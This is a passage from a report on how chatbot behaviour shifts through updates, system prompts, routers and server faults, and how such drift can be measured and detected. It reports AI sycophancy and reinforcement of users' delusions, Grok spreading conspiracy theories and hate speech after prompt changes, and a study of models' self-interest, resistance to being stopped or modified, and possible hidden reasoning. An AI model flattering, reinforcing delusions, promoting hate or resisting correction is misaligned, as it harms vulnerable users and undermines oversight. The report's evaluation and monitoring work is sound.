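| Referring the user to help | 0.81 ± 0.37 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.85 ± 0.27 | 1.50 ± 0.44 |

GPT-4o's worse behaviour through the API is unlikely to be due to chance, because the gap in bad behaviour is 2.7 times its standard error. GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API, but its gap in bad behaviour is less than half a standard error, and even the larger gap in good behaviour could be due to chance. The 40-fold difference in GPT-4o's referrals to help is a rough figure, because the API rate is so close to zero that one or two more referrals would have changed the ratio substantially.

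Testing through the API also exaggerated the difference between the two models. GPT-4o showed 6.5 times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5 through the API, but only 3.3 times as much in ChatGPT. A prediction that GPT-5 would show less than a fifth of GPT-4o's bad behaviour would have been correct on the API results but wrong on the ChatGPT results.

The results also depended on the length of the conversation. GPT-4o initially reinforced delusions and escalated the conversation more through the API than in ChatGPT, but the gap narrowed and disappeared after about turn 15. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and GPT-5 near the end. GPT-4o would therefore have looked more cautious than GPT-5 in a five-turn test.

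OpenAI's documentation said that gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to the GPT-5 snapshot then used in ChatGPT, so the API and ChatGPT should have provided very similar models. Kirgis and colleagues list several things that could still have differed, including the system prompt, tools, safety filters and further training of the model. They also mention the router that moved sensitive ChatGPT conversations to another model, but they found no indication that it was active for GPT-4o through the API.

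The router could explain much of GPT-4o's better behaviour in ChatGPT. From 3 October, OpenAI was sending conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, even if the user had selected an older non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o. Some of the answers that the researchers recorded as GPT-4o's may therefore have come from GPT-5. GPT-4o behaved better in the conversations about mania and psychosis than in those about conspiracies, which would fit this explanation. One research assistant noted that a GPT-4o conversation about mania or psychosis "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5 than 4o".

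That is only suggestive, because the study has no record of which model wrote each answer. ChatGPT would have named the active model if asked, but the question would have become part of the conversation and might have influenced the rest of it.

### A reversal under one alias

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results with tests from mid-August, soon after the release of GPT-5. Those tests came from Spiral-Bench, the benchmark on which the researchers had based their own study. Sam Paech, who created Spiral-Bench, co-authored the study. The researchers kept only the 14 of Spiral-Bench's 30 opening messages that matched theirs.

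In this comparison, the model behind gpt-5-chat-latest went from about ten to one in favour of bad behaviour to roughly the reverse, while GPT-4o hardly changed. The grader was a dated snapshot of GPT-5, so a change in the grader is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. Human graders marked only the October conversations, not the August ones, and found 2.6 times as much good behaviour as bad, a much smaller ratio than the GPT-5 grader found. A prediction that the model would show more good behaviour than bad would have been correct in October under either grader, but whether a prediction of five times as much was correct would have depended on the grader.

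Kirgis and colleagues also say the summer's Spiral-Bench results showed that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more. GPT-5 could have had a ratio of ten to one in favour of bad behaviour in August and still have been a considerable improvement, since GPT-4o's ratio through the API in October was about 44 to one.

### Whether the update of 3 October caused the reversal

OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5 Instant and published test results for it 24 days later, in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The addendum calls the old version gpt-5-aug-15 and the new one gpt-5-oct-3, but both were called GPT-5 Instant in ChatGPT.

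The share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on a new test of conversations in which users showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on a new test about unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Most other safety scores improved by less, and a few results got slightly worse. The extremism score fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and accuracy on a set of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%. The addendum does not include a test of sycophancy.

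OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly, so the old version was bound to score poorly. The improvement in ordinary use was probably smaller. On the mental health test, the share of failing answers fell by about 90%, while OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated a 65% fall in difficult mental health conversations with real users. OpenAI made both measurements itself, and warned that its estimates from real conversations could change as its methods improved.

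The update of 3 October could plausibly explain the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found. It was meant to change the behaviour they were measuring, it came between their two sets of results or very close to the second, and the alias was supposed to follow ChatGPT. This is an inference that Kirgis and colleagues do not make, and their appendix on ChatGPT's development in 2025 omits the update.

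The study dates the later tests only to early October. Any tests run on 1 or 2 October would have come before the update, which only began to reach ChatGPT users on the 3rd. If the ChatGPT tests took several days, they could have included both versions.

It is also unclear when the new version reached the API. OpenAI's announcement mentioned ChatGPT users but not gpt-5-chat-latest, whereas when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in March 2025, it said the new version was available in the API as chatgpt-4o-latest. The documentation implies that gpt-5-chat-latest should have switched to the new version when ChatGPT did, but it does not show that OpenAI made the switch that day.

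An earlier update could also have been responsible. OpenAI used the 15 August version as its baseline, but Paech ran Spiral-Bench on GPT-5 in mid-August and may have tested the previous version. If so, a change on 15 August could account for some of the reversal, as could any unannounced change in the next seven weeks.

Differences between the two test runs are a weaker explanation. The October requests went through OpenRouter, while the instructions in Paech's *Spiral-Bench* allow either OpenRouter or a direct connection. OpenRouter also supplied Kimi K2, which played the simulated user, in October, so the simulated user might have behaved differently than in August. But GPT-4o's results stayed steady, which makes this explanation less likely unless the differences affected only GPT-5.

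The sample was small, with 14 conversations per model in each month. The 20 answers within a conversation were also not independent, since a chatbot that accepts a delusion in one turn is likely to continue with it in the next. A modest change could easily have been chance, but a swing from ten to one in one direction to roughly ten to one in the other is much harder to dismiss as chance.

The model behind gpt-5-chat-latest therefore very likely changed between August and October, and the update of 3 October was fairly likely the main reason. OpenAI could settle the question by saying when it switched the alias to a new model, and the researchers could narrow down the timing by publishing the time of each request. Nobody can now repeat the ChatGPT half of the study, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

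Even a confirmed link would not help much with the business plan. Kirgis and colleagues reported the change over time only for good and bad behaviour as a whole, and OpenAI designed the update for people in distress. GPT-5 could have become much better at responding to someone in a manic episode without becoming any less likely to praise a terrible business idea. In October, it still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn in ChatGPT, after accounting for the human graders' strength ratings.

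## Behaviour changes without new weights

A forecaster who names a dated snapshot has fixed the weights, but the provider can still change how the model behaves. OpenAI deliberately changed GPT-4o's behaviour in April 2025 by patching its system prompt. xAI changed the behaviour of its chatbot Grok the same way several times that year, sometimes by accident. Server faults at Anthropic changed Claude's behaviour in 2025, and the settings of one of the company's coding products did so in 2026.

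### Grok's system prompt in May and July 2025

One version of Grok replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed that version's system prompt without authorisation, according to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated posts, including a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player's salary. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and xAI restored the previous prompt.

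xAI described the change as directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" but did not publish the wording. A version that circulated online came from Grok itself, and a chatbot's account of its own instructions can be wrong. It is also unclear how far the effects spread. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the established figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI did not say whether the same prompt was responsible. By 21 May Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported.

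After this episode xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. A forecaster could then, in principle, have specified the exact prompt a prediction applied to. In early July the published prompt gained instructions to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if Grok could substantiate them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that users were complaining of a shift to the right by 8 July.

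An update to other code caused a much worse change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when it accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's input. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

Willison first guessed that the published lines about media bias and political incorrectness were to blame. Two days later xAI blamed different lines, which it said it had identified through experiments that included removing parts of the prompt to see what changed. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", while others were instructions to match the tone of a post and reply like a human. xAI said these lines had led Grok to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including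 hate speech. Two testers who asked the same question in different threads could therefore have seen very different behaviour.

Willison pointed out that the line about offending people had never appeared in xAI's published prompts. A forecaster who copied the prompt from GitHub would therefore have specified a system that xAI was not running. xAI's explanation is plausible, but the company gave no figures from its experiments, and the published lines may have contributed too. Willison also relayed an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into such behaviour. If he is right, the prompt's effect depended heavily on the model's weights.

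The New York Times tested the prompts more directly by putting 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using system prompts that xAI had deployed at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok said with the 16 May prompt that it could not answer without neutral statistics. With the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A prediction that Grok would decline to pick a side would have been correct with the May prompt but not the July one.

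The Times found that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, to the left (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). Someone who knew only that Musk wanted a less "woke" Grok would have predicted the wrong direction for that third.

The Times's method isolates the effect of the prompt only if the weights behind the API stayed the same between tests. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, so anyone who compared the bot's answers on X before and after that date may have been comparing different weights as well as different prompts. On 15 July xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers. Willison reported another prompt change that day, in which xAI instructed Grok 4 to reason independently of Musk's stated beliefs. Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions when users asked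 for its own.

Restoring an old prompt does not always restore the old behaviour. Fortune reported that in February 2025 an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and that the company removed the instruction once users noticed it. But Grok's answers on the subject stayed milder, according to The Decoder. In tests that April, Grok no longer named the two men as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted something else, but outsiders could not tell.

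### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's customers had a different problem in August and September 2025. The company had not released new weights or rewritten a prompt, but three bugs were making some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives their causes and dates:

| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own API |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed on 4 September and fully rolled out by 16 September |
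| Misconfigured servers produced stray characters and code errors | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25–28 August |
| The same misconfiguration | Sonnet 4 | 25 August – 2 September |
| Software picked the wrong tokens | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September |

The routing bug sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour two days later. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two people could therefore have tested the same snapshot on the same day through different services and encountered the bug at very different rates.

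The misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who wrote in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer. A tester would probably notice that, but the token-selection bug was subtler. Claude is too large for one chip, so Anthropic calculates token probabilities across many. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so different chips could rank different tokens as the most probable. The software then sometimes dropped the most probable token.

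Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In August, believing it had fixed the cause, it removed the workaround. This exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a computer processes together). The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. If one token has a 98% chance and the only alternative has 2%, dropping the first makes the model always produce the second.

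Anthropic's tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports apart from the usual complaints. It denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

### How a partial fault changes the measured rate

Suppose that a model shows some behaviour in a fraction p of normal responses and a fraction q of faulty ones, and that a fraction f of all responses are faulty. A tester who cannot tell them apart will on average measure:

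observed rate = (1 − f)p + fq

Anthropic did not measure flattery, so the rates in this example are hypothetical. Suppose Sonnet 4 praised a plainly bad business plan in 5% of normal trials and 30% of misrouted ones. When the bug affected 0.8% of requests, a tester would have measured about 5.2%, which is hard to tell from 5%. In the worst hour, when it affected 16% of requests, the result would have been 9% (0.84 × 5% + 0.16 × 30%).

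A prediction of "fewer than 10%" would still have come true, because f would have to reach 20% for the observed rate to reach 10%. But if the normal rate were 7%, the observed rate in the worst hour would be 10.7% and the prediction would fail.

Faults more easily invalidate predictions about rare behaviour. If a model normally does something dangerous in 0.01% of responses, but in 5% of responses affected by a fault, then a fault that affects 0.8% of requests makes the behaviour five times as common.

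A single measured rate is not enough to identify its cause. A result of 9% could mean that 16% of responses were faulty and 30% of those contained praise, or that 8% were faulty and 55% of those did. It could also be the model's normal rate, with nothing wrong.

### Why sticky routing makes error bars too narrow

The formula gives the average result over many tests, but a single test's result could have differed greatly from that average because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted, and some were affected much more than others.

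Suppose a tester runs 200 trials in ten sessions of 20 during the worst hour, and the same type of server handles every trial in a session. The usual formula for the standard error treats the trials as 200 independent draws and gives √(0.09 × 0.91 / 200), or 2.0 percentage points. But the tester has drawn a server type only ten times. There is a 17% chance that all ten sessions are normal, and the tester will then measure about 5%. There is a 21% chance that at least three are faulty, and three faulty sessions raise the expected rate to 12.5%.

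Survey researchers correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, attributes to the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of trials per session, and ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same session. In this example ρ is the variance between sessions divided by the total variance:

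ρ = f(1 − f)(q − p)² / (0.09 × 0.91) ≈ 0.10

The design effect is therefore about 2.9, meaning the variance of the result is 2.9 times what the usual formula gives. This makes the standard error 3.5 points, and the 200 trials provide about as much information as 68 independent ones.

If all 200 trials ran in a single session, the usual formula would be even more misleading. A tester on a normal server would measure about 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 8%, while a tester on a faulty server would measure about 30%, with an interval of roughly 24% to 36%. Neither interval includes 9%, the average rate across all users.

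The same problem arises in other language-model research, for example when researchers ask a model each question several times and count every answer as a separate observation. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, warns that this understates the standard error and credits Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, with measuring the effect. One remedy is to average the trials within each group and calculate the standard error from those averages. This works poorly with few groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum.

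A tester would do better to run 200 sessions with one trial each. Trials run in the same hour share that hour's fault rate, so spreading them over several days also helps. Anthropic did not say whether a new conversation from the same account got a fresh chance of reaching a normal server, so even separate sessions may not have been fully independent.

### Claude Code's settings in March and April 2026

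The next spring, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the problem to three changes in its products:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March – 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
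| System prompt limited the length of responses | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The three changes affected Claude Code, a related kit for building software agents, and Claude Cowork, but not the API. Willison (2026) wrote that the models themselves were not to blame. The changes could have affected the outcome of a prediction about Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, but not if the same prediction had been tested through the API.

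Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside Claude Code, so this was not a silent update. Users could raise the effort again, but most kept the default. A tester who had set the level explicitly would not have been affected.

The bug came from an attempt to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once at that point, but it kept doing so on every later turn. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Because the bug appeared only after a long break, a researcher who ran automated tests one after another would never have triggered it.

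On the day it released Opus 4.7 in April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code for Claude to keep its text between actions to 25 words and its final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal tests. When it later ran a broader set, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction. For the first four days after the release, nobody outside the company could have used Opus 4.7 in Claude Code without the instruction.

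Three tests of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code within two weeks would have used the same weights under different conditions. A test on 5 April would have used medium effort by default and could have encountered the reasoning bug. Anthropic had corrected both by 12 April, when a second test could have run. A third test on 18 April would have run under the word limits.

InfoQ (2026) reported that Stella Laurenzo independently analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything she found, but her result suggests that a prediction about how Claude works, such as "it will read the relevant files before changing them", could have failed because of settings unrelated to the model's training. Anthropic was slow to reproduce the problems partly because many of its staff used different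 versions of Claude Code from the public.

### Whether a fault should count against a prediction

The best reason to count a fault is that it affected users. Someone deciding whether to rely on Claude Code cares how often it fails, whichever layer causes the failures. Faults are also common enough that a forecaster who assigns 99% to a claim about a product should have allowed for them.

A forecaster who claimed to understand Claude's habits did not claim to know about number formats in Anthropic's servers. If a fault decides the result, the score is weak evidence of that understanding. Suppose faults reverse one verdict in ten at random. An expert who would otherwise be right 90% of the time is then right 82% of the time, while a guesser stays at 50%. Each correct prediction multiplies the odds that the forecaster understands the model by 1.64 instead of 1.8. Including results affected by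 faults therefore makes predictions less informative about understanding, although they remain useful.

Excusing faults can also bias scores, since a forecaster has a reason to look for a fault only after a failed prediction. Evidence of a fault may also come too late. Anthropic published its account of the routing bug on 17 September 2025, six weeks after the bug began, and by then a tester could have already scored a forecast for August.

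What counts as a fault is unclear. Of the three changes to Claude Code, only the deleted reasoning was a bug in the ordinary sense. Anthropic chose the lower effort and the word limits deliberately, though it later regretted both. A fallback to another model is also a deliberate choice. xAI called its May prompt change unauthorised, but users still received the resulting answers. If a resolution rule excuses "faults" without defining them, a forecaster's score can depend on how the company describes the change.

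It seems fairest to count faulty responses when scoring predictions about a product and exclude them when scoring predictions about a model, as long as the forecaster said beforehand which kind it was. But excluding them is difficult. Anthropic published the share of requests that went to the wrong servers, not a list of them. Suppose a tester measured 9% praise and knew that 16% of the trials were faulty, but not which ones. If none of the faulty responses contained praise, the model's normal rate would be 10.7%, and the prediction of "fewer than 10%" would be false. If 30% of them did, the normal rate would be 5%, and the prediction would be true. To find out the normal rate, the tester would have to rerun the trials after the repair, while the provider still offered the same snapshot.

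## Detecting a change from outside

Anthropic's customers learned what had gone wrong with Claude in August 2025 because the company published an account in September. A forecaster who has to score a prediction before such an account appears, or whose provider never publishes one, has to check the system's answers for signs of a change.

### Repeating the same questions

The simplest method is to ask the same questions on the day of the prediction and again on the day of scoring, and compare how often the behaviour appears. Suppose that each test has n independent trials and that the system's true rates are p₁ and p₂. The standard error of the difference between the measured rates is then √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]. Testers usually call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens in about 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. For an 80% chance of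 detecting a real difference (80% power), that difference has to be 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

n = 2.8² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

A tester needs about 680 trials per version (7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025) to have an 80% chance of detecting that a behaviour's rate has changed from 10% to 15%, using a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. With 100 trials per version, the tester would detect the change only about one time in five.

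Many apparent changes are too small to distinguish from chance with the number of trials run. If a model praises a bad business plan in 3 of 50 trials (6%) in March and 7 of 50 (14%) in June, the difference is 1.3 standard errors. The tester would need about 220 trials per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. Detecting changes in rare behaviours takes far more trials. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

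Reworded versions of one question, like trials in one session, are not independent. In Kaplan's data the design effect was as high as three, which would raise the number of trials needed from 680 to about 2,000. A tester who used the same business plan in all 2,000 trials would learn very little about the model's reaction to other plans.

Checking too often causes false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) reran an ordinary 5% significance test every time a new observation arrived, as many companies do when they monitor their products. The test signalled a change in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. A forecaster can avoid this by fixing the comparison dates in advance or by using a test designed for repeated checks.

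### Model Equality Testing

A test of one behaviour needs many trials because it reduces each answer to a yes or a no. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses the full text of each answer instead. The method requires only a reference sample and the ability to send prompts and read the answers. The reference sample can come from published weights or from the same API at an earlier date. A closed model has no published weights, so a forecaster would have to collect the sample from the API on the day of the prediction.

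The test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both contain the same token. The statistic, an estimate of a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

average agreement within the old sample + average agreement within the new sample − 2 × average agreement between old and new

Suppose two old answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two new answers also match at 12, and an old and a new answer match at 9. Before scaling, the statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. For an unchanged system, it should be close to zero. To judge whether 6 is large, the tester can run a permutation test, shuffling the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculating the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a value that high, the tester concludes that the two samples came from different systems.

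Gao and colleagues first tried the method on open-weight models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each a Wikipedia fragment for the model to continue, and about ten answers per prompt. The test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarking, which hides a traceable pattern in the text, and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save money. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest form of quantisation, to 16 bits. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after one pass through 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning on code also changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles, so the test prompts do not have to match the subject of the change.

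In the summer of 2024, the researchers audited 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider) that were supposed to be running Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of the smallest model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. These results do not show whether any endpoint had changed over time. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, an audited company whose endpoints all passed. The researchers say they did not share the work with any provider before publishing it.

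### Log probability tracking

Some APIs return token probabilities, usually as logarithms, along with the sampled tokens. This makes small changes much easier to detect. If a token's probability falls from 30% to 26%, the returned probabilities show the fall almost directly, apart from small fluctuations that servers introduce. Detecting the same fall reliably from sampled tokens alone takes about 2,000 answers per version.

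Chauvin and colleagues built their monitoring method on this. The tester sends a prompt consisting of the letter "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities of the most likely candidates, which is between 5 and 20 of them depending on the provider. After repeating this several times on each date, the tester averages each candidate's log probability and calculates:

S = average over candidates of |old average − new average|

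The token in the example would contribute |ln 0.30 − ln 0.26|, or 0.14. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than the usual fluctuations would produce.

To measure how small a change the method could detect, the researchers created TinyChange, a set of 290 slightly altered versions of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned some on as little as one example, deleted a fraction of the weights in others and added random noise to the rest. They rated each detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. Log probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915 and Model Equality Testing 0.670. A quiz of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions had an AUC of 0.878, and its difference from log probability tracking could be due to chance.

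The costs differ far more. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check for a year costs $0.14 with log probabilities, $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with the algebra quiz. Log probability tracking was also the most sensitive when the researchers deleted weights. It could reliably detect the loss of about one weight in 1,000, while Model Equality Testing could do so only when about half were missing. All the methods poorly detected changes made with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

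The main limitation is access, because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. The 37 changes they suspected in live APIs also remain unconfirmed, although they flagged a change only when S was well above an endpoint's normal range. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the most stability.

The results give forecasters a rough idea of how often to expect a change. The suspected changes averaged 0.86 per endpoint per year. If they arrived at random, an endpoint would have about a one in five chance of changing within three months. The rate varied widely between providers and was highest at Fireworks, at 2.2 per endpoint per year.

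### B3IT and border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by most of the same team, removes the need for log probabilities. Its method, B3IT, uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the model's first choice.

The temperature formula explains why such prompts are useful. If two tokens have equal scores, each comes up half the time at any temperature. Suppose an update raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises to only 51%, but at a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 99%. A prompt for which one token scores far above the rest would give the same token before and after the update, so it would not help detect the change.

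Exact ties are surprisingly common, probably because computers round the scores and servers add small fluctuations. To find them, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference. Later checks use five prompts with three samples each.

The basic test reports a change if a token appears in one set of samples but not in the other. With only three samples, this would cause many false alarms, since all three samples from a tied prompt on an unchanged model are the same token a quarter of the time. For monitoring, the researchers therefore used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies, averaged over the prompts. For an evenly tied pair, three samples give an average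 distance of about 0.25 if the model is unchanged and a distance of 0.5 if the tie has broken.

B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on an expanded TinyChange with nine models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the next best method that reads only text scored 0.61. B3IT scored 0.87 on models fine-tuned for a single step.

The team then monitored 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. This confirmation is better evidence than the earlier study had, although the other seven changes remain unexplained.

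B3IT does not work on every endpoint. The team left out expensive models and found border inputs for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token. It also relies on a very low temperature, which callers cannot set for GPT-6 Astra.

| Method | What the tester needs | Hourly checks for a year | Findings in live APIs |
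|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text of the answers | $146 | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | $0.14 | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints in over four months |
| B3IT | One visible token at very low temperature | $2.20 | Changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days |

### Whether the predicted behaviour changed

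All three methods test for any change in a system's output. A forecaster needs to know whether the predicted behaviour changed, and it can stay the same when other output changes.

Some changes have no effect on behaviour. In one of the 37 cases found through log probabilities, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed, probably because the provider adjusted the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. Other changes have effects too small to matter. Suppose a provider moves a model to new processors and its rate of praise goes from 6.0% to 6.2%. A sensitive detector might flag the move within a day, while a test of praise would need about 225,000 trials per version to detect the difference. The prediction of "fewer than 10%" would be true of both versions.

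Other researchers have tried to make detectors ignore harmless variation. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for the ways honest providers alter a model's output, such as default system prompts and limits on which tokens the software may pick. These choices tend to make all the answers a little more or less typical of the model. If a provider secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model, only some of the answers look out of place. The method therefore corrects for the overall shift first and then counts the answers that still look improbable. *KBF* (2026) compares what models can recall at the edge of their knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions its developers tried and raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but so few comparisons are also compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

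A detector that ignores minor changes may still flag a change that is irrelevant to the prediction. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a more direct approach, in which the tester chooses a behaviour, a way to score it and a tolerance ε. The test measures evidence that the two versions differ by more than ε on that behaviour. For the business plan, ε might be three percentage points in the rate of praise. The tester can check the results as they come in without raising the false-alarm rate above the chosen level.

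A test that detects no change does not prove that the behaviour stayed the same. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, nearly nine in ten checks of 15 requests each would have contained no faulty answer. Someone monitoring an API would also miss a new system prompt or router that OpenAI had added only to ChatGPT. Even when a test does detect a change, the size of its statistic is a poor guide to how much a particular behaviour has changed. Gao and colleagues found that differences in their statistic accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps on a coding test.

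A forecaster can reasonably use a cheap detector to decide when to repeat the behavioural test, and then score the prediction on the result of that test. A forecaster who can afford only one of them should choose the behavioural test.

### Kaplan's test with known amounts of drift

A behavioural test that finds no change may have been too weak to detect one. Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, designed a test whose results include how large a change it could have missed. He tried it on two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen can reason before it answers, and the tester can switch this off.

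His main set has 30 questions, each in six wordings, and measures self-interest by testing whether the model declines resources or independence that its task does not require. Two other sets test whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests. Another language model labels the answers.

Kaplan began with a null test like the one Chen and colleagues ran on GPT-3.5 in 2023, taking two samples from each of the 40 combinations of model and settings in his study. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about three percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance alone at the 5% level. A three-point drop between two dates would therefore be little reason to think the model had changed.

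He then created drift of known strength. He fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and answers, replacing a share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. His baseline was the same model fine-tuned on correct answers only, so that the comparison would isolate the harmful content from the effects of fine-tuning in general. The table shows how Qwen changed:

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
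|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in good answers on self-interest, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in good answers on self-interest, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

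With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers looked almost the same as the baseline, but it gave far worse answers with reasoning off. In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before it was finished, reduced the drop at the 75% level from 21 points to 5.

Kaplan suggests that the training may have mainly affected how Qwen answers directly, because the harmful examples contained no reasoning. Reasoning may also restore the effects of the model's original safety training. He found little sign that the model was reasoning its way to a bad answer and then hiding it.

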